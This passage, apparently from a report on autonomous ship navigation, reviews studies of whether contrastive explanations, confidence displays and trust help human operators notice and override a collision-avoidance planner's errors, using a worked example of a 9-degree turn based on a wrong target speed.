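A more serious weakness is that the comparison always favours the system. The alternative comes from the same set of paths as the plan, and the planner has already found that none of them has a lower total cost than the plan. Any errors in the planner's data affect both paths.

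For example, with the target's speed at 15 knots, the software calculates that own ship will pass 0.66 miles astern if it holds its course and 1.03 miles astern if it makes the 9-degree turn. The explanation would read "Passes 1.03 miles from the target instead of 0.66." In reality, the turn would cause a collision. The explanation correctly describes why the planner chose the turn, but it would probably make the operator more likely to accept it.

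### Four officers and a plan they declined

In the study by Jose and colleagues, three of the four officers declined the plan for two ships approaching head-on because they wanted to talk to those ships. It is hard to say whether they were right, because the researchers planted no errors and did not set out to judge the officers' performance. A call could not have changed the simulated targets' behaviour, since they moved in straight lines whatever own ship did, but on a real bridge it might have been good seamanship.

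The only officer who accepted that plan said the comparison had helped. Jose and colleagues suggest addressing the other three officers' objection by studying explanations in systems that can communicate with other vessels.

The officers rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning. They were less sure that the explanations contained enough information to decide whether to accept a manoeuvre. This may be partly because the display lacked the radar plotting, full electronic chart and live camera view that a navigator would normally have. Three of the four officers wanted to select the alternative manoeuvre themselves, and officers also asked for alternatives with different CPAs and TCPAs.

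With only four participants, a three-to-one majority is weak evidence of what other officers would do. If the four were a random sample, the share of all such officers who would decline the head-on plan could be anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. Jose and colleagues also warn that the officers may have liked the explanations partly for their novelty.

### Was the system ever wrong?

Researchers can only measure whether people catch a system's errors if the system makes some. In the experiment with 34 navigators, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested understanding by asking participants to interpret the system's information. Three other studies tested something closer to the decision to accept or override a manoeuvre.

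Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (*When Transparency Fails*, 2022) tested whether people used an imperfect collision avoidance aid better when it displayed its confidence level. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (*Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance*, 2025) measured seafarers' trust in an autonomous ship that they watched in a simulator. The Antwerp survey by Jirak and colleagues covered a navigation assistant.

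| Study | Was the system ever wrong? | Did the researchers measure whether people caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jose and colleagues | No planted errors | No |
| Pharmer and colleagues | Yes, in 8 of 32 recommended turns | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | It broke the crossing rule in one of four runs, without a collision | No, participants could only watch |
| Jirak and colleagues | No | No |

### Advice that was wrong a quarter of the time

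*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes the confidence experiment in more detail. Fifty-six psychology students each worked through 40 short encounters on their own computers. In each encounter, an aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. Participants could turn 15 or 30 degrees either way but could not change speed. Half of the participants also saw how confident the aid was.

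| | Confidence shown | Confidence not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the aid overall | 75.3% | 72.2% |
| Followed correct advice to turn | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Followed wrong advice to turn | 60.6% | 51.3% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice in about 67 percent of the turning encounters with the confidence display and 68 percent without it. Following every recommendation would have been the right decision in 75 percent of them.

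The figures for wrong advice are less conclusive than the others. The difference of 9 percentage points has a standard error of about 8, so the display may have had no effect, or it may have made people much more likely to follow wrong advice.

The confidence figures may not have helped because they fell much less than the aid's reliability did. In the easiest encounters, the aid was never wrong and showed a confidence of 75 to 80 percent. In the hardest, it was wrong 41 percent of the time and showed 65 to 69 percent. Participants adjusted somewhat to the difficulty, following 81 percent of the advice in the easiest encounters and 64 percent in the hardest. They received a score after each encounter, so they may have learned from experience when the aid tended to fail.

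Surprisingly, participants in the experiment who followed wrong advice passed farther from the other ship on average (56 to 58 pixels) than those who rejected it (21 pixels). "Wrong" advice meant a turn with a worse combined score for safety, efficiency and the collision rules, so some of it may have been the safer choice. This makes the experiment a weaker test of whether people would catch a dangerous plan.

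In a companion experiment, 72 students learned beforehand which criteria the aid used, including the collision rules. Four of the 32 turns it recommended were wrong. Participants followed 72 percent of the correct turns and 68 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 66 and 85 percent in an earlier experiment where the aid ignored the rules.

A useful explanation should have this effect. But both the aid's calculations and the instructions had changed, the participants were different people, and there were only four wrong recommendations. The paper is also inconsistent about safety: according to its discussion of this experiment, participants kept safer distances than in the earlier one, but according to its general discussion, they did not.

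Still, the result supports explaining some things in training. An operator who already knows that the system weighs the crossing rule against distance does not need to read this during an encounter. This fits the National Academies' view that explanations mainly build understanding for later use.

Participants in both experiments were novices avoiding one ship at a time, and they encountered errors far more often than an operator of an approved system should. People may well become less watchful when errors are rare. Participants followed a larger share of the wrong advice in the experiment where only one recommended turn in eight was wrong, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to draw a firm conclusion.

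### Trust is a different measurement

People's stated trust in a system only roughly predicts what they do, though it is easier to measure than whether they catch the system's errors. In the experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, differences in trust accounted for 20 to 45 percent of the variation in how often participants followed the aid.

In a study by Song and colleagues, 26 seafarers watched a simulated 225-metre bulk carrier avoid a container ship approaching from starboard, an encounter much like the running example. The researchers told them the carrier was autonomous, but an experienced operator was steering it according to fixed instructions.

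The carrier turned to starboard in three of the four runs, once at the usual time, once early and once at the last feasible moment. In the other run, it turned to port at the usual time. After each run, participants rated how much they had trusted the ship at five stages, from the start of the voyage to the end of the encounter.

Their trust fell when the ship decided on a manoeuvre and carried it out, then partly recovered. They also trusted the ship less when it turned to port than when it turned to starboard at the same point in the encounter. Turning to port broke the crossing rule, a mistake any trained navigator could see.

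The way trust changed from stage to stage did not differ significantly between runs, so trust may have fallen during the manoeuvre partly because watching a close encounter is tense. If so, a fall in trust would be a poor sign that something was wrong. Participants also gave all five ratings afterwards, when they knew that the ships had missed each other.

Participants could not take control, so the experiment does not show whether someone who distrusted the port turn would have stopped it, or stopped it in time. The 9-degree turn would be a harder test because it goes to starboard, as a navigator would expect, and an operator who judged it by its direction would have little reason to distrust it.

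Jirak and colleagues argue that designers should aim for calibrated reliance, in which people rely on a system when that is justified and question it otherwise. By that standard, respondents in the Antwerp survey appropriately trusted the assistant equally in the simple and crowded scenes, because it was right in both.

Survey respondents first assessed each situation alone, then saw it again with the assistant's decision and explanation. Their own answers were generally right too, which may be why most did not change their minds. If some respondents had seen a wrong recommendation, the survey could have measured how many gave up a correct answer.

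One respondent feared that with such an assistant, the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself". Others worried that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic without it.

### Does more information lead to better interventions?

The best evidence that seeing a system's reasoning can help operators decide when to override it comes from outside shipping. The National Academies describe an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people managed several uncrewed vehicles with the help of a software agent. Participants who saw the agent's reasoning as well as its plan correctly rejected its bad recommendations more often, by 12 percentage points. Adding information about uncertainty raised that rate by another 14 points but barely increased acceptance of good recommendations, so a study that measured only acceptance of good recommendations would have missed most of the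 benefit.

However, the confidence figures did not help students steer, and the National Academies has warned that explanations can lead people to rely too much on automation. Some studies found this even when the explanations contained no meaningful new information, perhaps because an explanation that sounds competent is reassuring whatever it contains.

These findings are compatible if what matters is the kind of information. To catch an error, an operator needs something on the screen that would look different if the plan were wrong. The next table applies this test to the 9-degree turn, which is safe if the target is making 15 knots and causes a collision if it is making 10. The table assumes that the wrong speed came from AIS and that the radar is working properly.

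| Information on the screen | Target makes 15 knots | Target makes 10 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | "Passes 1.03 miles from the target instead of 0.66" | The same |
| The system's confidence | 90 percent | The same, unless the software has noticed that its sensors disagree |
| Speed in the plan, and speed by radar | 15 and 15 | 15 and 10 |

Only the last row gives the operator a chance to notice the error. The explanation and the confidence figure both depend on the incorrect speed. Adding more information of either kind would take the operator longer to read without making a good intervention more likely.

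Contrastive explanations are probably more useful for preventing needless overrides. When the system slows down because the parallel target blocks the ordinary turn, a comparison with that turn shows the operator why the ship isn't turning. Preventing needless overrides matters because most plans will be sound. If one plan in 1,000 is wrong and an operator overrides 5 percent of the sound ones, they will override about 50 sound plans for every wrong one they encounter.

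The same method is less helpful if the system has overlooked the parallel target and plans the ordinary turn. The explanation might mention only the distance from the crossing target. But it would mention only one cost even if the system had considered both ships, so the operator could not tell from the parallel target's absence whether the system had overlooked it.

Pharmer and colleagues suggest that comparing the passing distances different manoeuvres would produce might help people more than a confidence figure would. A designer could vary the assumptions in this comparison as well as the manoeuvre. For the running example, the comparison could look like this.

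| Target's speed | Clearance after a 9-degree turn | Clearance after a 30-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
| 15 knots | 1.03 miles | 1.92 miles |
| 12 knots | 0.47 miles | 1.55 miles |
| 10 knots | Collision | 1.25 miles |

An operator could see from this table that the small turn depends on a speed they have not checked, while the larger one works at all three speeds. The display's designers would have to choose which assumptions to vary, and the table would not help with any they left out. Nobody has yet tested such a table with remote operators, but an experiment with planted errors could do so fairly easily.

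### Being able to act on a doubt

An operator who spots an error also needs a way to correct it. In the 2023 talk, van de Merwe cites Endsley's point that transparency has limited effect without a means of control. If the operator could not override the 9-degree turn, an excellent display of it would help them understand the cause of the collision but not prevent it.

The controls can also give an operator too few choices. In the study by Jose and colleagues, the officers could only approve the plan or take over the vessel. The three who wanted to talk to the other ships had to decline a plan that they might have accepted after a short conversation. An operator ashore would benefit from more options, such as delaying the plan for a minute while making a call, or ordering one of the alternative paths that the software has already calculated and shown on the screen.

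An operator can also accept a plan and override it later. If the target were making 15 knots, its compass bearing would move from 045 to 040 degrees in the first six minutes after the 9-degree turn. If it is making 10 knots, the bearing stays at 045, which is a sign of a collision course. A display could show the expected bearing beside the actual one and alert the operator when they diverge.

At six minutes, the operator can still correct the mistake without a drastic manoeuvre. A course of 033 would clear the target by a mile. If the operator notices only after 12 minutes, own ship has to steer 049 to pass at the same distance, and the operator has to check that the water in that direction is clear.
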